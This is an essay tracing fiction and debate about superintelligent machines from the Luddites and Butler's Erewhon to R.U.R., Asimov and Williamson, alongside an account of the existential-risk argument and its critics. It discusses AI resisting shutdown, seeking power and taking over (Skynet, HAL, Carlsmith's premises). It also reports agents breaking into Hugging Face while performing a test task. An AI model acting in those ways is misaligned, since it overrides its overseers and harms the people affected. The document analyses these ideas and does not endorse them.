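# Fear of Superintelligent Machines in Culture, from the Industrial Revolution to Recent Fiction, and Its Effect on the Debate about AI Risk

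## What the fear is about, and how it differs from the argument

Fear of superintelligent machines is a recurring theme in fiction, film and public debate. In the usual plot, people build a machine to serve them, it becomes cleverer or stronger than they are, and they lose control of it. Stories about artificial servants are far older than this fear. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) traces them to Homer's *Iliad*, in which golden handmaids with minds and voices faithfully serve the god Hephaestus. Stories in which machines outgrow, replace or rule their makers mostly date from the two centuries since the Industrial Revolution.

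In September 2026, after a week of public warnings from people inside AI companies, the American broadcaster NPR used films to make sense of the news in *Cineplexity* (Nadworny, Brumfiel and Detrow, 2026). It played a clip from *The Terminator* (1984), in which a computer network called Skynet decides in a microsecond to exterminate humanity, and one of Jacob Coxon, an AI whistleblower, saying that a rogue AI could dominate people utterly. Detrow said he had been thinking about *The Terminator* for about two years. Brumfiel, who covers science, complained that *The Matrix* (1999), in which machines farm human bodies for energy, makes no sense thermodynamically. He admitted that he did not know what to make of the warnings, since nobody knows how the systems work.

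Their conversation mixed three questions, as conversations on this subject tend to: what happens in the stories, how the stories affect the people who watch and read them, and whether AI really could end or permanently disempower humanity. Answering one settles little about the others. Brumfiel's complaint about *The Matrix* is fair, but nobody's case for worrying about AI depends on machines using humans as batteries. Detrow's two years of thinking about a film are evidence that the film stays with people, not that AI is dangerous or safe. Coxon could be right about AI even if *The Terminator* is a poor guide to how a catastrophe would happen.

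### The terms

*Superintelligence* means a machine intelligence that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. This is close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) quotes. A program that can only play chess does not qualify, even if it beats every living player.

An *intelligence explosion* is one possible route to superintelligence. Machines able to improve machines build more capable successors, which do the same in a runaway process. Stephen Hawking gave the BBC a popular version in 2014, saying that once AI had passed human intelligence, it would redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate. The Free Press Journal's *From Fiction To Fact* (2026) revived the remark during the September alarm.

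The *singularity* is the point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and the future stops being predictable. Writers use the word in several senses. Baker (2024), in *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI*, a study of popular films, uses it to mean only the point at which machines become more intelligent than humans.

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes extinction, the collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment. Permanent disempowerment need not involve any deaths, since people might live on in comfort under systems they could not overrule.

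*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. This is harder than it sounds, because trainers often have to reward a stand-in for what they want. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) retells an example in which engineers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's top. The system learned to stand the red brick on its end instead.

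### The argument in four steps

The existential-risk argument is a reasoned case, as opposed to a story, that advanced AI poses an existential risk. It exists in many versions. Stripped down, it goes like this:

1. Machines may come to exceed humans, at least at the kinds of work that bring power, such as research, engineering, strategy, hacking and persuasion.
2. Capability does not guarantee good goals. A system can be excellent at getting results and still aim at the wrong ones, and its makers may not find out before they release it.
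3. Most goals give an agent reasons to gain resources and to resist shutdown.
4. Where a more capable agent and a less capable one want incompatible things, the more capable one may prevail, and humanity may lose control for good.

Philosophers call the idea behind step 2 the orthogonality thesis. It holds that intelligence and final goals have no intrinsic connection, so training a very intelligent system does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare. The idea behind step 3 is instrumental convergence. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) explains it with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A machine given this task would have a reason to stay switched on even if it had no attachment to its own existence. Money, information and computing power would also help it fetch the coffee, as they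 would help with nearly any other goal.

Carlsmith's version, among the most careful, has six premises. He adds that people will have strong incentives to build such systems, and he states separately that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Each premise is conditional on the ones before it, so the probabilities multiply. In 2021 he gave about 65% to the first premise, that the relevant systems would become feasible by 2070, and about 5% to all six, which implies roughly 8% for the other five together if the first is true. He raised the total to above 10% in May 2022. So Carlsmith, a leading exponent of the argument, thought at least one premise was probably false, but he still found the remaining chance disturbing. His version also relies less than some on an intelligence explosion, and it requires only systems that beat the best humans at some of the work listed in step 1, not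 full superintelligence.

Critics dispute all four steps. Against step 1, some doubt that such systems are feasible on the timescale in question. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that the efficiency of modern computing, which today's learning algorithms need, does not seem to be enough to bring about a singularity. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, whom Baker quotes, compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ng accepted that superintelligence was possible but disputed that it was imminent. His remark is at least six years old.

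Thorstad's objection to step 2 is more interesting. Russell imagined a superintelligent system that sets out to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run the trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that he called far from the best, and it refused for the right moral reasons. He argues that systems trained on most of what people have written are unlikely to misread an instruction so badly, and that no known case of a system learning the wrong goal comes close to the scale the argument requires.

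That counts against the older thought experiments, but a model's answers in conversation are weak evidence of how an agent will behave when given a task. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while working on a test. As Brumfiel remarked, nobody had told them to; they did it to carry out their task. The episode did not disempower anyone, but it suggests that a model can give sensible answers and still act unsafely.

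The dispute over step 3 is about how much the step is supposed to prove. Thorstad separates three claims: that power would help with most goals, that most intelligent agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Only the third supports the conclusion, and he finds that the usual defences do not establish it. He notes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

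Tarsney had earlier tried to state exactly what is true in the idea. He models an agent that gives each possible outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and always picks the option with the highest expected utility. To represent not knowing what the agent values, he draws its utilities at random, favouring no outcome in advance. Roughly, a goal is convergent if such an agent is more likely than not to pursue it. Power is convergent on several definitions. But often an agent's options cannot be ranked by power without knowing what the agent wants, and in those cases the result predicts nothing. It predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

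The two philosophers disagree less than they seem to. Thorstad's reluctant bank robber cares a great deal about people, while an agent with randomly drawn values has no special concern for them. How worrying step 3 is therefore depends on step 2, which is whether developers can reliably give machines the scruples that most humans have. Tarsney says he does not know how hard that will be.

Defenders of step 4 often point to chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on humans because humans are more intelligent. Carlsmith calls this suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but have never ruled them, and humans will design their machines, whereas chimpanzees played no part in designing humans. A few philosophers go further and deny that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe, for instance because humanity's successors might be wiser and more numerous.

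### What the steps leave out

None of the four steps mentions consciousness. Carlsmith requires that a system be highly capable, that it make and carry out plans, and that it have what he calls strategic awareness, which means only that its model of the world covers the effects of gaining and keeping power. Such a system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) compares futures in which AI is or is not conscious, and in which the public does or does not believe that it is. Retaliation is the route to human disempowerment that requires a conscious machine, while misalignment can lead to the same outcome even where no AI is conscious.

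The argument also doesn't assume that machines will hate people. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) reports that nearly all the scholarly accounts make a point of rejecting the robot uprising, which they regard as a projection of human feeling onto machines. The danger they describe comes from indifference. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats "Will AI Hate Humanity?" as the wrong question.

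The argument for AI risk does not depend on humanoid bodies either, and the Royal Society's explanation of why fiction is full of them has little to do with computing. People model all intelligent beings on themselves, including gods and angels. They also imagine machines doing human jobs. Film and television need bodies on screen, and the simplest way to provide them is to cast human actors, such as Arnold Schwarzenegger as the Terminator.

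Still, the films contain some of the argument. In *Terminator 2* (1991), Skynet becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it fights back. Apart from the self-awareness, this is step 3. HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), has no humanoid body, and it refuses to let an astronaut back on board because the mission is too important for him to jeopardise. A viewer could learn from HAL that a machine might resist interference for the sake of its task, which the philosophers take seriously, unlike the idea from Skynet that the trouble starts when a computer becomes self-aware.

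### Four hopes and four fears

The stories are about more than extinction. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 fictional and non-fictional works and identifies four hopes, each paired with a fear. The examples here are well-known works that contain both a hope and its paired fear.

| Hope | Fear | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: people lose their identity and become more machine than human | "Be Right Back" (2013), an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*: a bereaved woman buys an artificial copy of her dead partner and finds that it is not him |
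| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: nobody needs people any more | *WALL-E* (2008): machines do everything for the passengers of a spaceship, who can barely walk |
| Gratification: AI meets every desire, companionship included | Alienation: people no longer need each other | *Her* (2013): a lonely man falls in love with his computer's operating system |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: that power turns on its owners | *The Terminator*: the American military builds Skynet for defence, and it attacks humanity |

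*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) describes the hopes as a sequence. People want first to stay alive and healthy, then to be free of drudgery, then to enjoy the time they have gained, and finally to defend all this against others. Each hope becomes a fear if people do not control the machines. A passenger on the ship in *WALL-E* who could dismiss the machines and manage without them would be on holiday. The Royal Society also describes an analysis of a dataset of more than 100,000 film subtitles, in which control, or the loss of it, was a recurring theme in films about AI.

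Dihal argues in a Cambridge lecture that the hopes cannot be kept separate from the fears, because an imagined machine needs humanlike qualities to do what people hope for, and those qualities also give it the autonomy to refuse. Carlsmith's premise about incentives is similar. Companies have reason to build systems that can plan and have strategic awareness because these abilities are useful, but the same abilities would make a system dangerous if its goals were wrong. Unlike Dihal's machine, which can choose to disobey, Carlsmith's may only be pursuing, very competently, the goal that its training gave it.

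The four pairs describe English-language Western storytelling, and people's actual hopes and fears don't divide as neatly as the table does. When Cave and colleagues put all eight ideas to the British public, AI weapons and the perfect artificial friend, which the scheme counts as hopes, both worried more people than they excited. The uprising item is also much milder than its label. Its wording is only that AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us, with no mention of revolt or robots. Someone who thought this likely could have had Skynet in mind or been agreeing with little more than step 1.

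## Machines as rivals and successors, 1811 to 1909

The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines between 1811 and 1816 in the name of Ned Ludd, an imaginary leader. They were skilled men defending their wages and the reputation of their trades, and Binfield (2004), in *Writings of the Luddites*, considers it a mistake to use the word *Luddite*, as people now do, for someone who dislikes new technology. The fear that machines would replace humanity altogether also started from machines doing what people used to do, but it came later, mostly from writers who had read Charles Darwin.

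### What the Luddites wanted

Luddism began in the Nottinghamshire stocking trade. Early in 1811, knitters in the village of Arnold broke into workshops, removed the jack-wires that the knitting frames needed to work, and left the wires in churches. According to Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, they would return them if the employers paid fair prices in cash, hired only apprenticed workers, and stopped using wide frames to make "cut-ups", cheap stockings sewn from pieces of a larger fabric. The employers did not agree, and on 11 March the knitters reportedly smashed 60 frames.

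Stocking-makers had used the knitting frame for two hundred years, and the Luddites were selective about which frames they broke. In November they forced their way into a hosier's house at Bulwell, where one of them died of a gunshot. They destroyed all the wide frames and left the standard ones alone. *The Luddites and the Combination Acts* reproduces a declaration of 1 January 1812, signed from "Ned Lud's Office" in Sherwood Forest. Its author claimed that a charter of Charles II allowed the knitters to destroy any frame that made goods fraudulently, and listed the frames they would break, including those whose owners paid less than the agreed rates or did not pay in coin.

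In other counties the machines themselves were more of a threat. Yorkshire's croppers trimmed woollen cloth with hand shears weighing 40 or 50 pounds, and the shearing frame let less skilled workers do the job. In Lancashire the main target was the steam-powered loom, and attacks on factories often coincided with food riots. The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd* presents the Luddites in general as opponents of labour-saving technology, which fits Yorkshire and Lancashire better than Nottinghamshire. Hobsbawm's *The machine breakers* (1952) reports that the government deployed 12,000 troops against the Luddites, many more than Wellington took to the Iberian Peninsula in 1808. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime, and in January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York.

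Hobsbawm called this kind of machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". Knitters worked in scattered villages, often at frames they rented from their employers, and had no strike funds, so ordinary strikes were hard to organise and easy to undermine. Breaking the frames stopped anyone else from using them to do the strikers' work. Research publicised by the University of Cambridge found that most attacks involved only four to ten people.

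Workers opposed some machines because the machines saved labour, and Hobsbawm notes that the economist David Ricardo thought they had good reason. Even in those cases, the workers wanted to keep their jobs and their standard of living. Rioters in Lancashire between 1778 and 1780 spared spinning jennies with 24 spindles or fewer and destroyed the larger ones, which suited only factories.

The way Luddism ended supports this reading. Binfield attributes its end to wage concessions, cheaper food and the lifting of wartime trade restrictions, as well as to soldiers and spies. Wage concessions and cheaper food would not have calmed people who objected to machinery itself. The Luddites are therefore poor evidence that people have always feared machines, and nothing in their protests suggests that anyone in 1811 feared a machine that could think.

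### Machines that make machines

In 1816 the radical journalist William Cobbett tried to reassure the Luddites. Griffin reports his argument that the money employers saved on wages by using machines would pay for labour in other kinds of production. This is reassuring only if other kinds of production still need people. Building the machines was an obvious source of such work, so it mattered when observers noticed that machines had begun to build machines.

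In his essay "Signs of the Times" (1829), Thomas Carlyle called his own time the Age of Machinery and described the shuttle dropping from a weaver's fingers into iron ones that worked faster. He complained that steam was even being used to hatch chickens, which would put the brood-hen out of work too. He did not expect machines to succeed humanity, and worried more that people were becoming like machines, "mechanical in head and in heart".

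Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, trace the history of ideas about machines that reproduce and evolve, using mainly English sources. They discuss the Luddites' unease about work alongside a growing awareness that machinery could multiply itself. Their early example is *Coningsby* (1844), a novel by Benjamin Disraeli, the future prime minister. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter of their book on the subject, quotes the novel's passage on industrial Manchester. Disraeli's narrator wonders why anyone should deny that a machine is alive, since it breathes, moves and has a voice. He calls the sight of machines making machines "the mystery of mysteries" and finds it a cause for "awful" speculation, which Disraeli does not develop further.

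Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) gave other writers a theory to extend. In 1860 his American colleague Asa Gray explained natural selection with boats. People alter an old boat, keep the versions that work best and let the others disappear. If boats could breed, Gray added, they would pass the improvements on. Three years later Samuel Butler reversed the comparison and described machines as evolving.

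### Butler's argument

Butler was a Cambridge graduate who had gone to New Zealand to farm sheep instead of becoming a clergyman. In June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper, *The Press*, printed his letter "Darwin among the Machines", which is collected in *Canterbury Pieces* (Butler, 1914). He enlarged it twice, and it became three chapters of his satirical novel *Erewhon* (Butler, 1872), the first of which is "The Book of the Machines". The Erewhonians have destroyed their machinery, and the novel's narrator translates the treatise that persuaded them to do it.

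The argument begins with how fast machines have developed. In the letter, Butler compares the lever with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, and remarks that plants and animals have changed far more slowly. The Erewhonian author supposes that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years and asks his readers to consider how far machines have advanced in the last thousand. He is alarmed by how fast machines are turning into something else, not by any existing machine.

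Butler then proposes a mechanism for the evolution of machines. People preserve the variations that make machines useful, as nature preserves those that help animals survive, so "subservience to the use of man" does for machines what natural selection does for animals. He says that watches developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day drive clocks to extinction. He also identifies a vestigial organ, the little knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe, which he says descends from a broad base that kept the heat of the bowl off the table.

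Evolution also requires reproduction, and steam engines do not reproduce. In 1863 Butler conceded that machines would depend on people for this, at least until they developed reproductive organs of their own. *Babbage Meets Darwin* sets out the better answer he had by 1872. Clover has a reproductive system even though it needs bees to reproduce, and people could play the same role for machines. Butler has the treatise's author wonder whether man might become "an affectionate machine-tickling aphid". Each machine does not have to copy itself, either. Different machines can make different parts, as members of an ant colony specialise, and most machines are already made by other machines.

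The Erewhonian author argues that machines could become conscious, though he does not claim that engines are fully conscious. An observer of the young earth, then a hot and lifeless ball, would have thought consciousness impossible there too, he writes. His other example is a potato in a dark cellar, which sends its shoots towards the window. If this counts as a low form of consciousness, some machines may have the germs of it as well. If it does not, conscious humans must have descended from things with no consciousness, and conscious machines could do the same. He doubts that human moral influence would keep such machines in order, because he thinks it will never be safe to "repose much trust in the moral sense of any machine".

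The treatise ends in *The Machines* (Butler, 1872), where its author argues that people have come to depend on machines. Steam power has allowed the population to grow, so giving up steam would now cause anarchy. People will also keep accepting any arrangement that brings them better food and clothing at a lower price. In a passage quoted in *Babbage Meets Darwin*, he writes that the machines have "preyed upon man's grovelling preference for his material over his spiritual interests".

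He complains that many Erewhonians are content with this future. They expect humans to become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and they expect good treatment because the machines will need servants. The change will be so gradual that it never provokes a fight.

In the letter, Butler calls for war to the death against machines and the destruction of every one. To anyone who objects that this is impossible, he replies that people must already be slaves. The Erewhonian author is a little more moderate. He would like to destroy the last five hundred years of mechanical improvements but will settle for three hundred.

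Some of this is close to the modern existential-risk argument. The distrust of a machine's moral sense resembles the worry that capability does not guarantee good goals, and comfortable domestication would be a form of permanent disempowerment. However, Butler's machines do not seek power. They never seize control because people gradually hand it over by buying useful machines.

The evolutionary part of Butler's argument is the weakest. Natural selection favours traits that help an animal leave descendants, but people keep the machines that are useful to them, so it does not follow that machines would come to look after themselves at human expense. Butler's best reply is that buyers choose machines for cheapness and convenience, and nobody chooses them to keep humans in charge. That would be a reason to worry even if no machine were ever alive or conscious.

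### How far he was joking

Butler was clearly enjoying himself in the letter. He says that people would like nothing better than "a fertile union between two steam engines", but fears that their courtship and matrimony are a long way off. In 1865 he sent the same newspaper another piece, "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "drunken meditation"), which he introduces with a late-night glass of whisky and water. In it he corrects an earlier correspondent, who was in fact Butler himself, for mistaking machines for living things and predicting their triumph over mankind.

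Butler now argued that machines are extra limbs. An umbrella, in his account, is an organ for keeping dry, and a railway train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. On this view, people and machines can no more be at war than a man and his leg. But some people have many more limbs than others, and Butler called the Rothschilds the most astonishing organisms the world had seen.

*Erewhon* contains both theories. A second Erewhonian defends machines by calling them limbs, but he loses the argument. The one serious danger he sees is that machines will make physical strength matter less and the human body will waste away. Taylor and Dorin treat this fear as Butler's own and as a sign that he had grown more pessimistic. But Butler gave it to the machines' defender, so reading it as Butler's own view is risky.

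Reviewers took the chapters for a parody of Darwin. Butler denied this in his *Preface to Second Edition* (Butler, 1872), where he professed the deepest admiration for Darwin. He described the chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", aimed at a book he would not name, presumably Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion* (1736), a defence of Christianity. Since he called his own argument specious, he was not asking readers to believe it. In his *Preface to the Revised Edition* (Butler, 1901), he recalled that his second article had led him to a theory he still thought quite sound, but he made no such claim for the first.

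Butler probably did not expect steam engines to take over the world. But he rewrote the idea several times in nine years, and his passage about what would happen if steam power suddenly disappeared is not funny. *Babbage Meets Darwin* notes that the novelist E. M. Forster admired Butler's habit of "muddling up the actual and the impossible". Later readers could take up the idea without the joke, as the mathematician Alan Turing did when he cited Butler in 1951.

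### Machines that think, and machines that revolt

Other Victorians proposed similar ideas seriously. In about 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, read a paper to a Cambridge discussion club describing an imaginary learning machine. Its brain was a mass of wheels. Whenever two of them turned together, the machine would tighten a band between them, so that eventually one could set the other moving. Marshall supposed that the machine might make others like itself, with slight variations, and that natural selection would then improve them. A powerful one might discover laws that humans had missed and "dig for its own coal in places where coal was never heard of". None of this seems to have alarmed Marshall, who wanted to know how much of the mind a mechanism could explain. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, nobody published the paper until 1994.

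George Eliot connected the fear that machines would replace humanity to the older fear that they would take people's jobs. "Shadows of the Coming Race", a chapter of *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), is a conversation between the narrator and his friend Trost, who looks forward to a time when machinery will do all the unpleasant work. The narrator takes the idea further than Trost would like, imagining that machines will learn to supply, repair and reproduce themselves. They will put unskilled workers out of a job first and then the most gifted, who will "subside like the flame of a candle in the sunlight". People will grow pale and feeble and finally die out.

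The machines that replace humans in Eliot's account have no inner life. Butler's treatise held out the possibility of conscious machines, but Eliot's narrator thinks consciousness only gets in the way and machines will do better without it. They will carry on activities as complicated as human conversation, with "no consciousness there even to enjoy the silence". Butler's Erewhonian author recoils from the idea of humans losing their rank, while the objection in Eliot is that everything would still get done on a planet where nobody was there to benefit.

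Butler thought Eliot had "cribbed" *Erewhon*. *Babbage Meets Darwin* leaves the question open, since Eliot knew Darwin and had read his book within days of its publication. When Trost asks Eliot's narrator where these ideas come from, he answers that they seem to be "flying around in the air with other germs".

Unlike either of these writers, Reginald Colebrooke Reade had machines attack people, in two novels he published as W. Grove. In *A Mexican Mystery* (1888) a self-governing locomotive turns on people, and in its sequel, *The Wreck of a World* (1889), machines breed and make war on humanity. Reade kept the idea of breeding machines but dropped Butler's point that nobody would need to fight. *Babbage Meets Darwin* finds only passing allusions to self-reproducing machines in the last two decades of the century, but Reade's novels are an exception.

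### A machine that stops

Forster kept that point and dropped nearly everything else. In his short story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground in separate rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies their food, medicine and music. They spend their time exchanging ideas and can hardly walk. Taylor and Dorin include the story in their history because the Machine repairs itself with a "mending apparatus" and has evolved new tubes and nerve-centres, though Forster mentions these only in passing. He later acknowledged Butler's influence.

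In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), the Machine breaks down rather than rebels. It has no plans or wishes that could conflict with anyone's. The music develops faults and the bathwater begins to smell, and people complain to a committee, then get used to it. No one alive understands the whole Machine. When the mending apparatus itself needs mending, nobody can do it, and the underground cities die. Butler's Erewhonian had warned of a general collapse if steam power suddenly vanished, and Forster's story depicts such a collapse.

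People in the story are in danger because they have forgotten how to live without the machine. A stupid machine would have been just as dangerous, and the plot does not require superintelligence, a badly chosen goal or a struggle for power. Some of Forster's characters can still live without it, though. Kuno, a young man who has been to the surface, tells his mother as they are dying that he has seen people living there.

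## The artificial servant that rebels, and the one that obeys too literally

Forster's Machine breaks down without turning on anyone, but in most of the famous stories about artificial servants, the servant either turns on its maker or causes a disaster by doing exactly what its master told it to do. Writers often confuse the two. In a 2023 article in the Taipei Times, the historian Stephen Mihm listed the sorcerer's apprentice among the precedents for the idea that artificial helpers could rebel. But the enchanted broom in that tale obeys the apprentice's order to fetch water, and keeps fetching it until the house floods.

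The two plots call for different remedies. A rebel might have behaved if its maker had treated it better, but kinder treatment would not have stopped the broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" from flooding the floor, because it was already doing what it was told.

### Frankenstein's neglected creature

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), the student Victor Frankenstein brings a creature to life and runs away from it because it is hideous. When he returns to his rooms and finds it gone, he claps his hands for joy. The creature learns to speak by secretly watching a family in their cottage. When it shows itself to them, the son beats it. It saves a girl from drowning, and her companion shoots it. It begins to kill only after this, starting with Victor's young brother. It tells Victor, "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend."

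Shelley therefore gives the violence a cause that a better parent could have removed. She comes closest to the later fear that our creations will replace us when the creature asks for a mate and promises to leave Europe with her. Victor starts making a female but tears her apart, afraid that the pair would breed and endanger the human species. In revenge, the creature kills Victor's friend and his bride.

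Some readers take *Frankenstein* as a story about slavery, and the creature does use the language of slavery. It calls Victor "Slave" and tells him, "You are my creator, but I am your master;—obey!" In 1824, six years after the novel was published, the British foreign secretary George Canning warned the House of Commons that freeing the enslaved people of the West Indies at once would be like making the creature in a recent romance, which had a man's strength but no sense of right and wrong. He left out the neglect that made the creature dangerous in the novel.

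Victor Frankenstein makes his creature because he hopes a new species will bless him as its creator, not because he wants a servant. He never gives it any work, and it resembles an abandoned child more than a slave.

### Čapek's manufactured workers

The slavery reading fits the Czech writer Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* much better. Čapek published the play in 1920, and it opened in Prague in January 1921. He took the word *robot* from *robota*, Czech for forced labour. His Robots are made of artificial flesh, not metal. In the first English version, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (Čapek, 1923), the factory mixes the ingredients for a thousand Robots at a time in a kneading trough and weaves their nerves in a spinning mill. The engineer who designed them left out everything that did not help with work, such as feeling happy or wanting to play the piano. A Robot costs 150 dollars, down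 from 10,000 fifteen years earlier, and running it costs three-quarters of a cent an hour.

Helena Glory, who visits the factory hoping to free the Robots, mentions that her town council hired some as street-sweepers. Domin, the general manager, corrects her, saying that the council bought them. Ten years later, while the Robots besiege the house, he explains that he wanted to turn humanity into an aristocracy "nourished by millions of mechanical slaves".

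Class is also a major theme of R.U.R. American workmen smash the Robots that have taken their jobs, and other people arm the Robots against the workmen. In their manifesto, the Robots call man a parasite and order one another to kill everyone, preserve the factories and return to work. They spare one man, the builder Alquist, because he works with his hands as they do.

Kinyon (1999), in *The Phenomenology of Robots*, reads the revolt through the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel's account of master and slave, in which a master wins his position by risking his life but then depends on the slave, who does all the work and learns to master things by working on them. Radius, the Robot in charge of the factory's library, makes a similar complaint. He tells Helena that the Robots can do everything, while people only give orders. He does not want a master, and he wants to be master over people. Czech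 speakers can leave out the word for "I", and Kinyon points out that Radius first uses it when he says he wants to be master. He wins, but the people he wanted to rule are dead and cannot acknowledge him as their master.

The class reading has limits. In the English translation, the manifesto comes from the "first International organization" of Robots, which sounds like a communist congress, but Kinyon shows that in the Czech original it is the first *racial* organization. Čapek also published an essay in 1924 on why he was not a communist, and Kinyon finds that Radius, who claims to speak for all Robots while seeking power for himself, resembles Čapek's portraits of communist leaders.

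A more serious difficulty is that ordinary Robots have no grievance. When Helena asks Domin's typist, a Robot called Sulla, whether she would let someone cut her to pieces, Sulla says yes. The characters disagree about what made Robots capable of resentment. Dr. Gall, the factory's physiologist, confesses that he secretly altered a few hundred Robots, chiefly by making them more irritable. Helena says he did it because she asked him to give them souls. She had hoped that Robots who were more like people would not hate people, but Domin replies that nobody can hate man more than man.

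Busman, the business manager, calculates that only about one Robot in a million has Gall's improvements, and he blames the number of Robots instead. The Spectator (1923) traced the revolt to pain, which Gall had introduced so that Robots would stop damaging themselves at work. If Gall or the reviewer is right, exploitation alone did not cause the revolt, since the Robots put up with it until Gall made them more human.

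The First World War may explain as much of the play as slavery does. Jordan writes in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’* that the war's mechanical and chemical weapons appalled Čapek, who told a London paper, "The product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands." Klíma, in *Čapek's Modern Apocalypse*, names the war and Czech independence as the two experiences that shaped Čapek's work. In the play, governments buy Robots as soldiers, and Gall calls it criminal of old Europe to have taught them to fight. Čapek also thought that London's critics had paid the Robots too much attention, and replied that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots", as quoted in Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*.

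Humanity is also dying out before the Robots reach the factory. Women have stopped having children, apparently because nobody needs people any more. Universities petition for fewer Robots, but the shareholders refuse, governments want more for their armies, and manufacturers order them "like mad". This is close to Butler's idea that people would hand over the world by buying useful machines.

### *Metropolis*, where the workers revolt

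Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927) is even more plainly about class. Labourers live underground and work exhausting shifts at the machines that keep a city running for the rich above them. In one scene the owner's son sees a machine turn into Moloch, a god who devours human sacrifices, and workers march into its mouth.

The robot in *Metropolis* never rebels. The city's master, Joh Fredersen, has the inventor Rotwang give it the face of Maria, a young woman whom the workers trust, so that it can discredit her and provoke them into violence. Rotwang, who has his own grudge against Fredersen, secretly directs the robot to ruin him, and it obeys. The workers do revolt, and when they wreck the machines they flood their own homes and nearly drown their children.

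The film ends with a handshake between the workers' foreman and Fredersen, with Fredersen's son as mediator, so it does not take the workers' side against the owners either. Lang's audience could fear the machine, the mob and the master at once. *Metropolis* is therefore good evidence that stories about robots are often about people, though it is hard to draw a single political message from it.

### Brooms, wishes and laws

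In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (1797), the apprentice uses his absent master's spell to make a broom carry water for a bath, but he has forgotten the word that stops it. When he splits the broom with an axe, both halves carry water. His order was sensible when he gave it, but it did not specify when to stop.

The wish in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw" (1902) has a different gap. A man uses a magic paw to wish for £200 but doesn't specify how the money should come. His son is then killed by machinery at work, and the company sends the family £200 in compensation. The harm is less accidental than the broom's, since the holy man who enchanted the paw wanted to show that people who interfere with fate come to grief.

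Isaac Asimov arrived at this plot while trying to get away from the other one. When he began to publish robot stories in 1940, he was tired of robots that destroyed their makers, and he named the fear behind them the *Frankenstein complex*. He later explained that engineers put hilts on knives and insulation on wires, and he expected them to build safeguards into robots too. His own safeguards were the Three Laws of Robotics:

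1. A robot may not hurt a human, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. It must obey humans, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. It must protect itself, unless that conflicts with the First or Second Law.

Asimov first set out the laws in full in "Runaround" (1942), a story about how they go wrong. Two engineers on Mercury, Powell and Donovan, need selenium to repair the equipment that shields their base from the sun. Donovan sends a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a pool. Hours later they find Speedy running in circles around the pool and reciting Gilbert and Sullivan as if he were drunk.

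Powell works out that the laws act on Speedy's brain like forces of different strengths. Donovan gave the order casually, so the Second Law pulls Speedy towards the pool only weakly. Speedy was expensive, so his manufacturer had strengthened the Third Law. Gases near the pool could corrode him, so the Third Law pushes him away harder as he gets closer. He circles the pool at the distance where the two forces balance.

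The engineers use chemicals to make the area more dangerous, hoping to drive Speedy home, but he settles into a wider circle. Finally Powell walks out into heat that will soon kill him, and Speedy rescues him because the First Law now outweighs everything else.

Asimov had replaced the murderous robot with Speedy, a well-meaning one that could still get people killed. Nobody in the story makes an unreasonable decision. Both men would have died without the selenium, but the order did not mention that, so the First Law did not affect Speedy's behavior until Powell put himself in danger.

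Asimov also gave his fictional engineers a great advantage over real ones. They can write a rule in plain English and build it into a robot's brain, and the robot will follow it as far as the other rules allow. Even so, the rules can have results their makers never chose. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the machines that manage the world economy extend the First Law from individual people to humanity as a whole, and quietly sideline anyone who threatens their control. Susan Calvin, the stories' expert on robot psychology, thinks this is wonderful.

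In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots called humanoids arrive in a small town with instructions to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. Almost anything people enjoy doing could cause harm, so the humanoids stop them from doing it. They operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy. Their inventor, Sledge, made their central computer tamper-proof because he did not trust other people to leave it alone, and now he cannot change it himself. When he tries to destroy it, the humanoids operate on him too, and he wakes up contented.

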